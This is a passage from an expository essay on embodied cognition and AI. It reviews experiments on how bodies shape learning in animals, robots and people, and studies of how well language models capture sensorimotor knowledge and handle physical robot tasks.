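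An agent that hired different couriers in different cities would look flexibly embodied under Yampolskiy's wording, if hiring people counts as controlling them. On Goertzel's account, the couriers lack most of the marks of a body part. The agent uses them for a task and then lets them go, and it receives their messages and pictures but doesn't sense through their eyes and hands. They also have their own minds and can refuse, misunderstand or do something better than it asked. "Socially dependent" is the more accurate label for the agent. If it and its couriers worked together closely enough, they would begin to form a mindplex.

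Barandiaran and Almendros argue that a language model can also help form a person's intention, not just carry it out, and they call the agency that the two produce together "midtended". A writer who accepts a suggested sentence halfway through a thought and builds the next paragraph on it may be an example. It would be hard to settle which was acting for the other, and a theory that treats either one as the other's limb would leave out how they produced the paragraph together.

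## How do sensors and limbs shape what animals and robots can learn?

Goertzel predicts that a physical body pushes a mind towards rules of thumb about geometry and energy, and that social life pushes it towards rules about agents and roles. The reason is that learning what to ignore takes up some of a mind's limited memory and time. Goertzel argues that this is often easier to learn for one domain of experience than for everything at once, so limited minds tend to develop specialised parts for sight, sound, social life and so on. An animal that spends its days handling objects gets a lot of practice at ignoring whatever doesn't affect them, while one that depends on company gets practice at guessing what others will do. Goertzel expects a mind of the second kind to hold inner conversations with others even when they are absent.

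For the prediction to be right, bodily experience has to influence thinking well beyond the movements it came from. Researchers in embodied cognition, the study of how bodies affect thought, have made several claims about that influence, and some are much easier to establish than others:

- The body supplies the data for learning, because an animal that moves finds out what its movements do.
- The body does part of the work that a brain or computer would otherwise have to do.
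- Concepts are built out of bodily experience, so understanding the word "throw" partly consists of using the brain's machinery for throwing.

The tradition draws on philosophy, psychology and robotics. In *The Embodied Mind*, Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch argued that cognition depends on the kinds of experience that come from having a body with particular abilities to sense and move. The linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson argued that reasoning and language grow out of bodily experience, citing metaphors such as "grasping" an idea. Metaphors are weak evidence by themselves, since a speaker may say "grasp" without thinking of hands. Experiments that change what a body can do, or compare people whose bodies differ, are more informative.

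### Moving and being carried

In the best-known experiment of this kind, in 1963, the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein raised kittens in the dark and put them in pairs in a lit carousel for three hours a day. One kitten could walk, and a linkage carried the other around as the first one moved, so both received equivalent visual stimulation. Held and Hein then tested the kittens on a "visual cliff", a sheet of glass with a solid surface just beneath it on one side and a visible drop on the other. The kittens that had walked could tell the shallow side from the deep side, but those that had been carried showed no sign of doing so.

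Held's explanation was that each movement an animal makes normally has its own regular effect on what it senses. When a kitten steps forward, nearby things look larger, and its brain can relate that change to the signals it just sent to the muscles. The carried kitten saw the same change, but its brain had sent no such signals. In the previous section's terms, it had almost no empowerment over its view, except by moving its head.

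In 1970 Hein and colleagues had each kitten see with one eye while it walked and with the other while the carousel carried it. Each kitten later passed the cliff test with the first eye and failed with the second. Because the same animal both passed and failed, general timidity or slow reactions from riding in the carousel can't explain the failures.

Attention is another possible explanation. The one-eye experiment doesn't rule it out, since a kitten may look around less when it is being carried. In 1988 Richard Walk and colleagues let some carried kittens watch toy cars race around a track. Others could drive a go-cart by lifting their heads to close a switch. The kittens that paid more attention to their surroundings learned to tell the two sides of the cliff apart, although they had not walked, while kittens with similar exposure to light but nothing to hold their attention did not.

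The go-cart kittens still controlled where they went, so their results fit a broad version of Held's idea. The results from the kittens that watched the cars are harder to reconcile with it. Other researchers also had trouble reproducing the original result.

Held and Hein asked volunteers to mark the corners of a square while looking through a prism that shifted their view sideways. The volunteers learned to correct for the shift if they moved their own hands, but not if an experimenter moved their hands for them. In a later study, people who walked around wearing prisms adapted, while people in a wheelchair didn't, even when they drove it themselves.

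Several other laboratories then found no significant difference between active and passive movement, and some found adaptation with no movement at all. They proposed that the volunteers learned from the mismatch between where they saw their hand and where they felt it to be, which is the same whoever moves the hand.

These results support a modest version of the claim about data. Moving oneself is a very good way to learn how sensations depend on actions, and it probably also keeps an animal's attention on its surroundings. But there are other ways to learn to see depth or to correct for a prism.

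The experiments also suggest that what an animal learns by moving may not transfer when it uses a different part of its body or moves in a different way. The kittens' skill didn't pass from one eye to the other, and driving a wheelchair didn't help people adjust their walking. These results make Goertzel's prediction harder to support, because it assumes that habits acquired through the body spread to other kinds of problems.

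### Bodies that make learning easier

Held varied the experience of animals with the same kind of body. In *Embodied intelligence via learning and evolution* (2021), Gupta, Savarese and colleagues instead varied the body and kept the learning method the same. Their simulated creatures had a ball for a head and up to ten cylindrical limbs, joined by motorised hinges. Every creature started with no knowledge of how to move and learned to control its body by reinforcement learning.

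Each run began with 576 random bodies, which practised for 5 million steps each. The program repeatedly picked four creatures at random and copied the body of the one that had earned the most reward at the end of its practice, making a random change such as an added limb, a longer leg or a joint with a smaller range of movement. The new creature replaced the oldest one in the population. It inherited its parent's body but nothing its parent had learned, so it had to practise from the beginning. A run trained about 4,000 bodies over an average of ten generations.

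The creatures evolved in three environments. The first was flat ground, the second had randomly generated hills, steps and rubble, and the third had the same rough terrain plus a box that the creature had to push to a target. Gupta and colleagues took the ten best bodies from each environment and made them learn eight new tasks from scratch, five times each. The tasks included patrolling, climbing a slope, getting past obstacles and moving a ball.

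| Where the body evolved | Compared with bodies from flat ground |
|---|---|
| Rough terrain | Better on five of the six agility and stability tasks, about the same on the two manipulation tasks |
| Rough terrain with a box to push | Better on seven of the eight tasks |

When the creatures had only a fifth of the practice, both groups had a larger advantage over the flat-ground bodies. Since every creature started with an untrained controller, the differences came from the bodies.

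Gupta and colleagues conclude that complex environments produce bodies that are better at learning new tasks. But the advantage may instead come from the harder environments having more in common with the tests. One test was to push a box up a slope, and the bodies that had evolved with a box had forward-reaching arms that worked like pincers or claws. Bodies that had evolved on rough terrain without a box had no advantage in manipulation, as we would expect if similarity mattered. However, similarity less obviously explains why the box-pushers also had an advantage on tasks with nothing to push. To separate the effects of complexity and similarity, researchers would need many more than three environments, including complex ones that have little in common with the tests.

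Later generations of bodies also learned faster, and the average practice needed to reach a fixed level of performance fell by half in ten generations. On flat ground, for example, one eighth-generation creature matched its first-generation ancestor's final score in a fifth of the time. Selection depended only on performance at the end of practice, so the program did not directly reward fast learning.

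Gupta and colleagues call this a morphological Baldwin effect. "Morphological" refers to the form of the body. Baldwin had conjectured over a century earlier that behaviour which early generations have to learn can gradually become instinctive. In the simulation, the creatures inherited bodies that made the behaviour easier to learn, but they did not inherit the behaviour itself.

One reason may be that the later bodies were more stable and used less energy per unit of mass to reach a goal. Their total mass increased, so they didn't save energy by becoming lighter. Within a generation, the more efficient bodies also tended to learn faster and perform better. These are correlations. An experiment that changed efficiency while leaving the rest of the body alone would be stronger evidence that efficiency speeds up learning.

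A robot that learns quickly may also not be the one that can learn the most. *Shaping the Evolutionary Dynamics of Robot Morphology via Adaptive Control Learning* (2026), a study of soft robots, calls measuring "morphological intelligence" an open challenge. It proposes fitting a curve to each robot's performance as it learns, to estimate how fast the robot improves and its "true potential", the highest performance its body would allow. For example, a low, wide robot might learn to shuffle within minutes but never run, while a tall one might fall over for hours before eventually overtaking it. An evolutionary program that stopped training too early would keep the low robot.

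### Legs that walk without a controller

Gupta and colleagues suggest that the better bodies in their study made more use of passive dynamics, the motion that a body's weight, shape and contact with the ground produce without any command. A passive walker relies only on passive dynamics. It is a pair of mechanical legs that walks down a gentle slope with no motor, sensor or computer. While one leg supports the machine and tips forward over its foot, the other swings through like a pendulum. When the swinging foot lands, the legs swap roles, and gravity replaces the energy lost in the impact.

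We can see why the machine keeps a steady speed by replacing the legs with something simpler, a wheel that has spokes but no rim and has all its weight at the hub. As it rolls downhill, one spoke after another hits the ground. Let Kₙ be the wheel's energy of motion just before the nth landing, r the fraction that survives the impact, and G the energy that gravity adds before the next landing. Then:

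Kₙ₊₁ = rKₙ + G

The energy is steady when K = G/(1 − r). With spokes 30 degrees apart, r is cos² 30°, or 0.75, so the steady energy is 4G. If a push raises the energy to 20% above this level, the excess falls to 15% at the next landing, 11% at the one after that, and less than 5% after five landings. A faster wheel loses more energy in each impact but gains no more from gravity, so it slows down. A slower wheel loses less and speeds up, provided it still has enough energy to roll over the next spoke. The wheel's shape and weight alone correct its speed, which a computer could also do by measuring the speed and braking or accelerating.

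We can also calculate from the slope how much energy the walking takes. A walker of mass m that descends a slope of angle γ at a steady speed loses mg sin γ of energy for every metre, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Dividing this by the walker's weight, mg, gives the cost of transport, which is sin γ, or 0.052 on a slope of 3 degrees.

Engineers have built powered versions that walk on level ground, using small motors at the hips or ankles to replace the energy that the slope supplied. These motors only need to add a little energy at the right moment in each step. A conventional walking robot's motors drive every joint along a planned path, so it spends energy pushing and braking legs that would swing by themselves.

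A walking robot's computer and sensors may use more energy than its motors. Suppose a 5 kg powered walker moves at half a metre per second and loses as much energy per metre as it would on the 3-degree slope. It needs 1.3 watts of mechanical power, or 2.6 watts of electricity if its motors are 50% efficient. If its computer and sensors draw another 5 watts, they use about twice as much power as the motors. A body that needs less control could therefore save energy in the computer as well as the legs.

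A purely passive walker can't stop, turn or climb, and a large enough stone will knock it over. Its legs are designed to solve one problem, and a robot that has to cope with many kinds of ground needs motors and some form of control. Gupta and colleagues' creatures combine body design with learned control, and those with the best limbs have less to learn.

Roboticists such as Rolf Pfeifer call this contribution morphological computation, meaning computation done by the body. The word "computation" is debatable, since a stone rolling downhill could then also be said to compute. One way to make the idea more exact is to measure how much simpler a robot's controller can become while the robot still behaves intelligently. *Shaping the Evolutionary Dynamics of Robot Morphology* attributes measures of this kind to Polani, one of the inventors of empowerment, and to Rückert and Neumann. It adds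 that such methods mostly work only for simple systems or require a lot of computation. The passive walker is an extreme case by such measures because it needs no controller.

### Robots without detailed world models

A robot can also save computation by using its sensors more often. In the 1980s, many mobile robots built a detailed internal model of their surroundings, planned a route through the model and then moved. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, built robots that connected sensing to action more directly. He organised their controllers in layers, each producing a complete behaviour. One layer might steer the robot away from nearby objects, a higher one might make it wander, and a still higher one might send it towards distant places. Each layer works from current sensor readings, and higher layers can override lower ones.

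If somebody moves a chair into its path, a robot that relies on a stored model has to detect the change, update the model and plan a new route. Brooks's kind of robot turns when its sensors detect the chair, and it never had a record of where the chair used to be. It would score higher on the Umeå taxonomy's scale of intertwining than a robot that finishes sensing before it starts planning.

A robot needs the least internal modeling when its sensors can detect everything it needs to know. To avoid a chair, it can use what it senses in place of much of a model. But if its battery is running low and its charger is two rooms away, beyond the range of its sensors, it needs some memory of where the charger is.

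Passive walkers and Brooks's robots make a strong case that a well-designed body, closely connected to its surroundings, can reduce the work a controller has to do. For the walker, engineers can calculate how much the body contributes and check the result by building it without a controller. But these examples only involve walking and getting around obstacles, so they give little reason to expect that having legs improves language understanding.

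### Moving towards a sentence

Many supporters of embodied cognition believe that bodies help people understand sentences. They hold that someone who hears "Meghan served Michael the volleyball" understands it partly by simulating the movement, sights and sounds of the game in the brain systems that people use to move, see and hear.

The action-sentence compatibility effect was among the earliest behavioural evidence for this view. Arthur Glenberg and Michael Kaschak reported it in 2002, and *Two Challenges to “Embodied Cognition” Research And How to Overcome Them* describes their study as perhaps the most-cited cognitive psychology experiment in the field. Participants judged whether sentences made sense, and answered by moving a hand towards or away from their body. In an experiment with 35 people, they responded faster when the movement matched the sentence, for example when they moved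 the hand towards themselves after reading "Art handed you the pen". The difference was 155 milliseconds, about 9% of the average response time of 1,766 milliseconds. Another of Glenberg and Kaschak's experiments found a difference of 170 milliseconds, also about 9%.

In *A pre-registered, multi-lab non-replication of the action-sentence compatibility effect (ACE)* (2021), Morey, Kaschak and colleagues tested the effect in 18 laboratories. Glenberg also took part, and the team published its method and criteria for success beforehand. It recruited 1,492 people and analysed the results of 1,278, after excluding left-handers and people who made too many errors or did not know enough English. Participants listened to each sentence while holding down a button. If the sentence made sense, they released the button and pressed another one, either nearer to the body or further away, depending on the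 colour of a square on the screen. The main measure was how long they took to release the first button.

| | Glenberg and Kaschak's first experiment | Native English speakers in the replication | Non-native speakers in the replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 35 | 903 | 375 |
| Effect on response time | About 9% | Between −0.6% and 0.4% | Between −1.2% and 0.9% |
| Standardised effect size (d) | – | 0.0036 | −0.019 |

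The ranges for the replication are 95% confidence intervals. The standardised effect size, d, compares an effect with the ordinary variation in the data, and psychologists usually call 0.2 small. The team had decided in advance that any effect below 2.5% would be negligible. Native speakers took an average of 1,935 milliseconds whether or not the movement matched the sentence. None of the 18 laboratories found a statistically significant effect.

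*Embodied Processing at Six Linguistic Granularity Levels*, a consensus paper, defends the effect. It points out that almost every laboratory's results had two peaks, one for people who responded faster when the sentence and movement matched and one for people who responded more slowly. It also notes that the procedure was complicated, because participants had to decide on every trial whether to respond, and the direction of the response could change each time.

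Two opposite effects could cancel out in an average. But the original theory predicted faster responses for matching movements, so supporters now need to say in advance which people or conditions will produce each effect. A simpler procedure might also help. However, the psychologist Megan Papesh had already failed to find the effect in eight of nine experiments, including two that closely followed the original.

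The replication tested only one version of one task. Morey and colleagues say it doesn't settle the wider question, and they point to experiments with other hand movements and to brain recordings that show motor activity while people process language. This activity doesn't prove that understanding requires the motor system, because it might come after understanding. Similarly, seeing a picture of a dog brings the word "dog" to mind, but people don't need the word to recognise the animal. To find out whether the motor system is necessary, researchers need to test whether people who have never been able to perform an action can still understand it.

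### Understanding hands without having them

An influential theory of how people understand each other's actions is based on mirror neurons, brain cells found in macaque monkeys that are active both when the animal acts and when it sees another perform the same action. According to this theory, someone watching a person cut with scissors covertly imitates the movement, and understands it because they know what they would be doing if they made it themselves. A person born without arms can't imitate hand movements this way, so the theory implies they should find hand actions harder to recognise.

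Vannuscorps and Caramazza (2016), in *Typical action perception and interpretation without motor simulation*, compared five people born without typical upper limbs with 27 people who had them. Participants watched an actress mime familiar actions, such as playing the guitar, as the experimenters revealed more and more of each video. All five recognised the actions as well as the comparison group, and needed no more of the video to do so.

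In a second test, the participants saw only a few dots of light marking an actor's main joints, so they had to recognise the actions almost entirely from movement. Three of the five recognised significantly fewer arm actions than leg actions compared with the other group, but the remaining two did slightly better on arm actions.

Vannuscorps and Caramazza (2023) returned to the question with three more participants in *Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions*. The eight participants still recognised ordinary mimed actions as efficiently as the comparison group. As a group, however, they were significantly less accurate at recognising arm actions than leg actions from the dots. The researchers changed their earlier conclusion and now suggest that covert imitation helps when an action is hard to see. It may keep a movement in memory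 a little longer, much as silently repeating a phone number helps people remember it. In line with this, people born without upper limbs are also worse at remembering meaningless hand postures for a few seconds.

The original five participants, all described as "born without upper limbs", had different bodies. One had typical hands a few centimetres below the shoulders, and two had hands with missing fingers, so these three could perhaps imitate some hand actions. The other two had no hands and also recognised the mimed actions normally, so the main result doesn't depend on the first three. These two people are enough to show that someone without hands can recognise hand actions normally, but they are far too few to show how most people recognise them.

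Studies of patients with brain damage give mixed evidence on whether people need the motor system to recognise actions. Many people with damage to the motor system have difficulty recognising actions, and studies that map the damage link this difficulty to areas involved in planning movement, along with parietal and temporal areas. But the damage usually extends beyond the motor system and often affects attention or other abilities. One patient, J.R., progressively lost the ability to perform actions as several motor areas wasted away, but over three years continued to recognise actions as quickly and accurately as healthy people.

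Another case raises doubts about how psychologists detect simulation. When people judge whether a picture shows a left or a right hand, they take longer if the hand is in a position that would be awkward for them. Researchers took this as a sign that people mentally move their own hands to match the picture, as *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* explains. *Effect of biomechanical constraints in the hand laterality judgment task* reports on a man, DC, who was born without upper limbs and had never felt phantom ones. He was as fast and accurate as other people, and awkward positions slowed him down too. He must have had some other knowledge of how hands move, and people with hands might be using the same knowledge.

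Similarly, *Efficient recognition of facial expressions does not require motor simulation* reports that some people born with facial paralysis recognise expressions efficiently, although they can't imitate them. It acknowledges that people who can move their faces may still use simulation, and that the paralysed participants may have compensated with unusually good visual skills.

Supporters of motor theories can therefore fall back on a more moderate position. *Reflections on Gregory Hickok's The myth of mirror neurons* accepts that mirror neurons aren't the fundamental basis of understanding actions, but argues that motor regions still contribute to it. The results with the dots of light support this position, but not the stronger view that a concept such as "cutting" has to be formed from one's own experience of cutting.

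Brain imaging shows that the brain responds to tools and hands in much the same way in people born blind, people born without hands and people with typical bodies. The area that specialises in letters, by contrast, develops only if a person learns to read. The brain evidently needs particular experience for some of its specialisations and can develop others without it. People who lack a sense or a limb can also learn from other people's descriptions. Language models depend on such descriptions far more heavily, because they learn about colours and textures mainly from text.

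### From bodily skills to habits of thought

The best-established claim is that the body itself does part of the work of control, at least for movement. The claim that the body supplies data for learning also holds, as long as it allows that other sources could serve too. The strong claim that understanding an action requires having been able to perform it has failed its clearest tests, because people can understand actions they have never been able to perform. It is still an open question whether people's own movements add something to concepts they could also have acquired in other ways.

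These experiments give Goertzel's prediction little direct support. Gupta and colleagues' creatures became more energy-efficient although nothing selected for efficiency. The measured improvement was in their bodies, and each new creature began with an untrained controller, so this is not direct evidence of the energy-based heuristics he had in mind. None of the experiments compare minds that grew up with and without company, so they provide no evidence about rules based on agents and roles.

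A direct test would train two copies of the same learning system, one on handling objects and the other on negotiating with other agents. Both would then work on problems that involve neither, such as scheduling or planning a budget. If Goertzel is right, the first should more often treat the problem as one of space, distance or effort, and the second should more often look for parties with interests and roles. The two would need equally varied training, because otherwise we couldn't tell the effect of having a body from the effect of having more varied experience.

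## What can a system without a body know about the physical world?

Language models learn about apples from people's descriptions and, in many cases, photographs. Long before such models existed, researchers argued about whether second-hand knowledge could be enough.

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad described the symbol grounding problem, the question of how symbols in a system can mean anything if the system connects them only to other symbols. A dictionary, for example, defines "apple" as the fruit of a certain tree and "fruit" as the part of a plant that contains the seeds. A reader who knew none of the words could follow the definitions forever without finding out what any of the words refers to.

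*Post-Embodied AI* (Goertzel, 2004) uses the word "apple" to show what grounding would add. A system that can see, smell, grab and throw apples can connect the word to many nonverbal patterns, such as how the stems curve and how an unripe apple's bitterness differs from that of other fruits. People could in principle put all these patterns into words, but they have never done so for most of them. Small words such as "in" are even harder to define. Cyc, a large database of common-sense facts in formal logic, had 14 definitions of "in", and Goertzel thought that none quite captured what people learn from thousands of examples.

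### A body and other sources of knowledge

In his essay, Goertzel argues that a body is very useful but not necessary for artificial general intelligence, software that can learn to deal with new kinds of problems by itself. Besides grounding words, a body gives a mind practice in reasoning. A child who pushes blocks through holes is learning how "through" works, and may later apply the same reasoning to getting a law through a parliament. Controlling a body also trains a mind to pursue goals over different lengths of time, and keeping track of its own body prepares it to keep track of its own thinking. Goertzel accepts that a mind could learn each of these skills in some other way, but having a body lets it learn them together.

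He doubted the alternatives available in 2004. Cyc contained well over a million statements and still fell short of what a small child knows. He thought teaching by conversation was sounder, because people often convey more than they realise, but he suspected that conversation alone would be "very, very painfully slow".

Goertzel therefore recommended a "post-embodied" system, which has at least one body but also gets knowledge from other sources. Its developers would let it act in a simulated or real world, talk with it about what it saw there, and load it with written facts and databases. Suppose they tell it that after X gives Y to Z, Z has Y. The rule doesn't specify whether X still has Y. X no longer has a ball after giving it away, but may still have a cold after giving it to a friend. Nobody could write down every such exception, so the system would start from the rule and refine it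 by watching people give things to each other. Goertzel recognised that, unless the designers were careful, what the system learned by watching might not fit with what it had been told.

Goertzel's example of a mind with few senses is Helen Keller, the American writer who was blind and deaf. She experienced the world mostly through touch, and her teacher communicated with her by tracing letters on her hand. Yet she became articulate and, in his view, developed basically a full understanding of the world. He concludes that an AI system's body doesn't need all the human senses. He also thinks touch is the most important sense for having a body, because skin marks the boundary between oneself and everything else. He would therefore rather build a robot with sensitive skin all over than one with a camera and a few bump sensors.

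Keller is weaker evidence about minds with no body. She had hands and could feel hunger, warmth and pain, and she could see and hear until she was nineteen months old.

### What large text collections made possible

Goertzel also considered whether a system could learn common sense from the internet. He granted that the necessary facts were already there, at least implicitly. But a program would need a good command of language to extract them, and it would need common sense to acquire that command. He proposed to break the circle with a database of basic facts in simple English.

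Language models learn about grammar and the world together, without a database of world knowledge. A network that learns to predict text improves a little whenever it learns something about either. To continue "Ben gave Izabela the ball, so the ball now belongs to", it helps to know how "gave" works in a sentence and what happens to a ball when someone gives it away. Each gain helps the network learn more from later sentences, so neither kind of knowledge has to come first.

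Goertzel was closer to the truth about the slowness of learning without a body. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, cite an estimate that a person would need 20,000 years to read the text used to train a model such as GPT-3. Children learn to talk in a few years, from far less language and with the help of a body. Learning from text alone is therefore very inefficient, but computers process text so quickly that developers could train models this way anyway.

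Goertzel wanted a system to experience a world from early on and to use written knowledge alongside that experience. Developers of language models are approaching the same combination by starting with written knowledge and later adding pictures, sound, tools and robots. Only some of these models have so far acquired anything like a body.

### Comparing how people and models rate words

Xu and colleagues studied which parts of human concepts a model can learn from text. They compared the model with human ratings from two existing collections. In the Glasgow Norms, 829 people rated words on qualities such as pleasantness, excitement and size. In the Lancaster Norms, 3,500 people rated how strongly they experience things through six senses, including sensations from inside the body, and through actions of five body parts. For a flower, a person might rate sight and smell high and movements of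 the torso low.

The researchers put the same questions to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 and Gemini. They used 4,442 words for the senses and movement and 5,553 for the other qualities, and ran each model four times. When asked how strongly they themselves experienced something, the models kept replying that they had no body, so the researchers had to change that one instruction to ask how strongly human beings experience it.

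GPT-4's ratings of words had a Spearman's rank correlation with the average human ratings of 0.93 for pleasantness, 0.76 for touch and 0.66 for actions of the hand and arm. This correlation is 1 when two raters put the words in the same order and about 0 when the two orders are unrelated.

The team also checked whether each model agreed with individual people as well as those people agreed with each other. With four models and 18 qualities, there were 72 comparisons:

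| What the ratings were about | Comparisons | No clear evidence that the model agreed less well |
|---|---|---|
| Qualities not tied to a particular sense or movement | 28 | 16 (57%) |
| Senses | 24 | 4 (17%) |
| Movement | 20 | 2 (10%) |

GPT-4 accounted for all six successes on senses and movement. The failures are more informative than the successes because the test is fairly lenient. A model trained on many people's writing may give something like an average opinion, and an average usually agrees with individuals better than they agree with each other.

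Xu and colleagues suggest two explanations for why the gap is especially large for movement. People may write less about how they move, or knowledge of movement may depend on having a body in a way that knowledge of colour does not. If the first explanation is right, supplying the missing information in words or numbers should improve a model's performance.

Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, extra training on human ratings of how words relate to the senses and movement. They then compared which words the model and people treated as similar, using 1,572 English words. The correlation rose from 0.192 to 0.724. Training on Dutch ratings also raised the correlation for the English words, to 0.577. The Dutch ratings covered only the senses, but training on them still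 raised the correlation for movement from 0.105 to 0.345.

So a model can come much closer to human ratings without a body. But when the researchers trained the model on questions and answers instead of ratings, its ratings hardly improved. Training on ratings may have taught it how people fill in this kind of questionnaire without teaching it much about bodies.

### What pictures add and what they leave out

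GPT-4 and Gemini were trained on images as well as text, while GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 were trained only on text. If the images made a difference, the newer models should have improved most on the qualities that people associate with sight. Xu and colleagues measured this association from the human ratings and found that it was strong for how easy something is to imagine (0.69) and almost absent for taste (0.01).

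The strength of the association explained about 70% of the variation across qualities in GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5, and 26% of the variation in Gemini's improvement over PaLM 2. Touch was among the qualities that benefited, perhaps because a photograph of a rough or silky surface also gives some idea of how it feels.

This comparison can't isolate the effect of the images because it used finished commercial products. OpenAI and Google changed other things between the two generations and published few details. GPT-4's ratings of taste suggest that some of those changes mattered too, because they improved on GPT-3.5's even though pictures carry very little information about taste. GPT-3.5's agreement with individual people about taste was 2.79 standard deviations below people's agreement with each other. For GPT-4, the difference was only 0.05.

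*Embodiment in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Kadambi, Aziz-Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) discusses what is still missing from multimodal models, which take in images or sound as well as text. One example uses figures made of dots of light, like those in Vannuscorps and Caramazza's second test. Gemini 2.0 could not recognise a simple dot figure as human. Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better, but even a small rotation could mislead it, and one model mistook a slightly rotated figure for a constellation. Models also scored poorly on several benchmarks that test reasoning about space, objects and actions.

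Kadambi and colleagues distinguish this external embodiment, which concerns interaction with the world, from internal embodiment, the body's relation to its own condition. Animals constantly monitor conditions such as temperature, blood sugar and water balance, and keep them within narrow limits. A multimodal model can describe hunger but has no such state to regulate. The researchers argue that models need a similar internal state if they are to generalise as people do and behave well towards others. They cite experiments in which simulated agents helped each other only when their internal states were linked.

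Those experiments concern helping, so they do little to show that a system needs hunger to understand food. Kadambi and colleagues acknowledge that no benchmark for multimodal models yet measures internal embodiment. The models' difficulty with dot figures is easier to test, and the improvement from one Gemini model to the next suggests that training can reduce it. Lacking a body might still contribute to this difficulty, since people born without upper limbs had more difficulty with arm movements than with leg movements when they saw only dots.

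### Newer models and free associations

In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) tested 21 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, focusing on abstract words such as "justice". Their two methods gave very different results.

In the first, the models rated 751 nouns on 14 scales covering things such as the senses, movement, emotion and social life. The best model's ratings had an average correlation of 0.76 with people's ratings, compared with an estimated 0.89 between groups of people. Larger models did better.

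In the second, each model listed four things that came to mind for each of 293 abstract nouns. The researchers sorted the answers into sensations and movements, feelings and inner states, social matters, and verbal associations. They checked whether models and people used each category for the same words. The best correlation between a model and people was 0.37, compared with 0.97 between groups of people, and larger models did no better. The models gave more verbal associations and fewer feelings than people did, and they resembled each other much more than they resembled people.

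The human answers in the second test came from a German study, while the models worked with English translations. This difference may explain part of the gap, but probably not most of it, because another experiment with different words and participants produced similar figures of 0.33 and 0.91.

Chlapanis and colleagues conclude that the models have information about bodily and emotional associations but don't use it as people do unless someone asks for it. They argue that scale alone probably won't change this. Another possibility is that training chat models to give helpful explanations encourages them to answer "justice" with something like a definition.

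All these studies measure how closely models resemble people, but a system could know a great deal about the physical world and still associate words differently than people do. An engineer from another planet might have no human feelings about bridges and still build good ones. Tests that require a system to complete a task measure what it knows more directly.

### FrontierMath and passing the butter

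Goertzel's 2004 essay gives chess as an example of something programs can do well without a body. Two years later, in *The Hidden Pattern*, he imagined a bodiless mind that only proves mathematical theorems. Language models have improved at mathematics very quickly. Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, a collection of difficult mathematics problems maintained by the research organisation Epoch AI. According to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, a September 2026 QbitAI article, the best score was about 5% when Tier 4 appeared in July 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6% by September 2026. The model then solved the last problem that no AI system had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning too easy to distinguish between the best models.

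The two scores come from different versions of the test. The original Tier 4 had 50 problems. In June 2026 Epoch AI published a corrected version with 43, in a revision that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. But errors can't explain most of the rise. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems were faulty and the best model of 2025 had solved all of them correctly, its score would still have been under 50%.

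This supports Goertzel's view that a mind can do mathematics without a body of its own. It doesn't show that mathematics could develop without any bodies, because the models learned it from people who count on their fingers and draw diagrams.

In *Butter-Bench*, Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues (2025) made the clearest comparison between language models and people on physical tasks. They connected the models to a small wheeled robot with a camera and a map, and asked the models to help deliver butter in a home or office. The robot had no arms, and software handled the details of driving, so the models only had to decide where to go, what to look at and when to send a message. Three people controlled the same robot through a web page with the same tools, without knowing the tasks or the layout beforehand.

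| Task | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Average of six models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the delivered packages | 100% | 63% | 100% |
| Work out which bag contains butter | 40% | 43% | 100% |
| Notice that the user has moved and ask where they are | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Wait until the user confirms taking the butter | 20% | 10% | 67% |
| Plan a long route in short stages | 40% | 20% | 100% |
| Complete the whole delivery | 40% | 27% | 100% |
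| Average | 40% | 27% | 95% |

The people and the models used the same robot, so a better body can't explain why the people did better. The people interpreted the robot's camera images using their experience of homes, walls and other people, while the models relied on what they had learned in training. When planning routes, the models repeatedly chose points on a straight line to the target, even when a wall was in the way. One model tried to drive down some stairs, and the models began to avoid stairs only after the researchers told them that the robot had wheels.

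Some of the failures were in tasks that require an understanding of what people expect rather than of physics, such as noticing that someone has left the room or waiting for them to take the butter. Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which had extra training in reasoning about physical settings, scored 27%, less than the general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Each model attempted each task only five times, so Gemini 2.5 Pro's 40% is 12 successes in 30 attempts, one more than Claude Opus 4.1 achieved. The difference between models and people is too large for the small sample to matter much. The models are also a year old.

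In 2026 researchers moved on to robot arms, which demand more precision. *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (2026) tested nine general-purpose models on six tasks with real arms. The models could manipulate objects in various ways, but they weren't yet precise or efficient enough to finish the tasks within a practical number of actions. Their performance doubled every 53.9 days between July and October, a rate that would produce nearly a fivefold rise over the full four months. Four months is a short period for predicting a trend, and a low score is easier to double than a high one.

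*Embo-Harness* (2026) reports that general-purpose models have begun to match, and sometimes outperform, models made specially for robots. When they had to set an arm's joints directly, without training for the task, they succeeded 20% of the time. They also tended to propose movements of similar size however long the robot had to make them. A plausible explanation is that they learned mostly from text and still pictures, which rarely show how fast something moves.

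Other tests found that even the newest models are far from reliable:

- *Gym-Anything for Robotics* (2026) gave three leading models 25 realistic tasks in a simulated world, and none of them completed any. On 25 easier tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with 32%. Success fell as the robots gained more joints to control.
- For *AgentRoboCritic* (2026), people judged 400 individual actions from tests in which GPT-6 Astra controlled robots, and 34% were successful. The researchers collected the sample to check an automatic judge, so it may not reflect the model's overall success rate.

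A score of zero is hard to interpret unless people have tried the same tasks with the same controls, as they did in Butter-Bench. Speed allows a rougher comparison. Epoch AI estimates that robots typically take 3 to 10 times as long as people.

GPT-6 Astra solves research-level mathematics but often fails to move an object to the right place. A mathematics problem is stated completely in symbols, and so is its answer. A person picking up a cup has to find out how heavy and slippery it is while lifting it, and rarely writes any of this down. The contrast is an example of Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks easy for people are often hard for machines, and vice versa.

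### Whether text can amount to understanding

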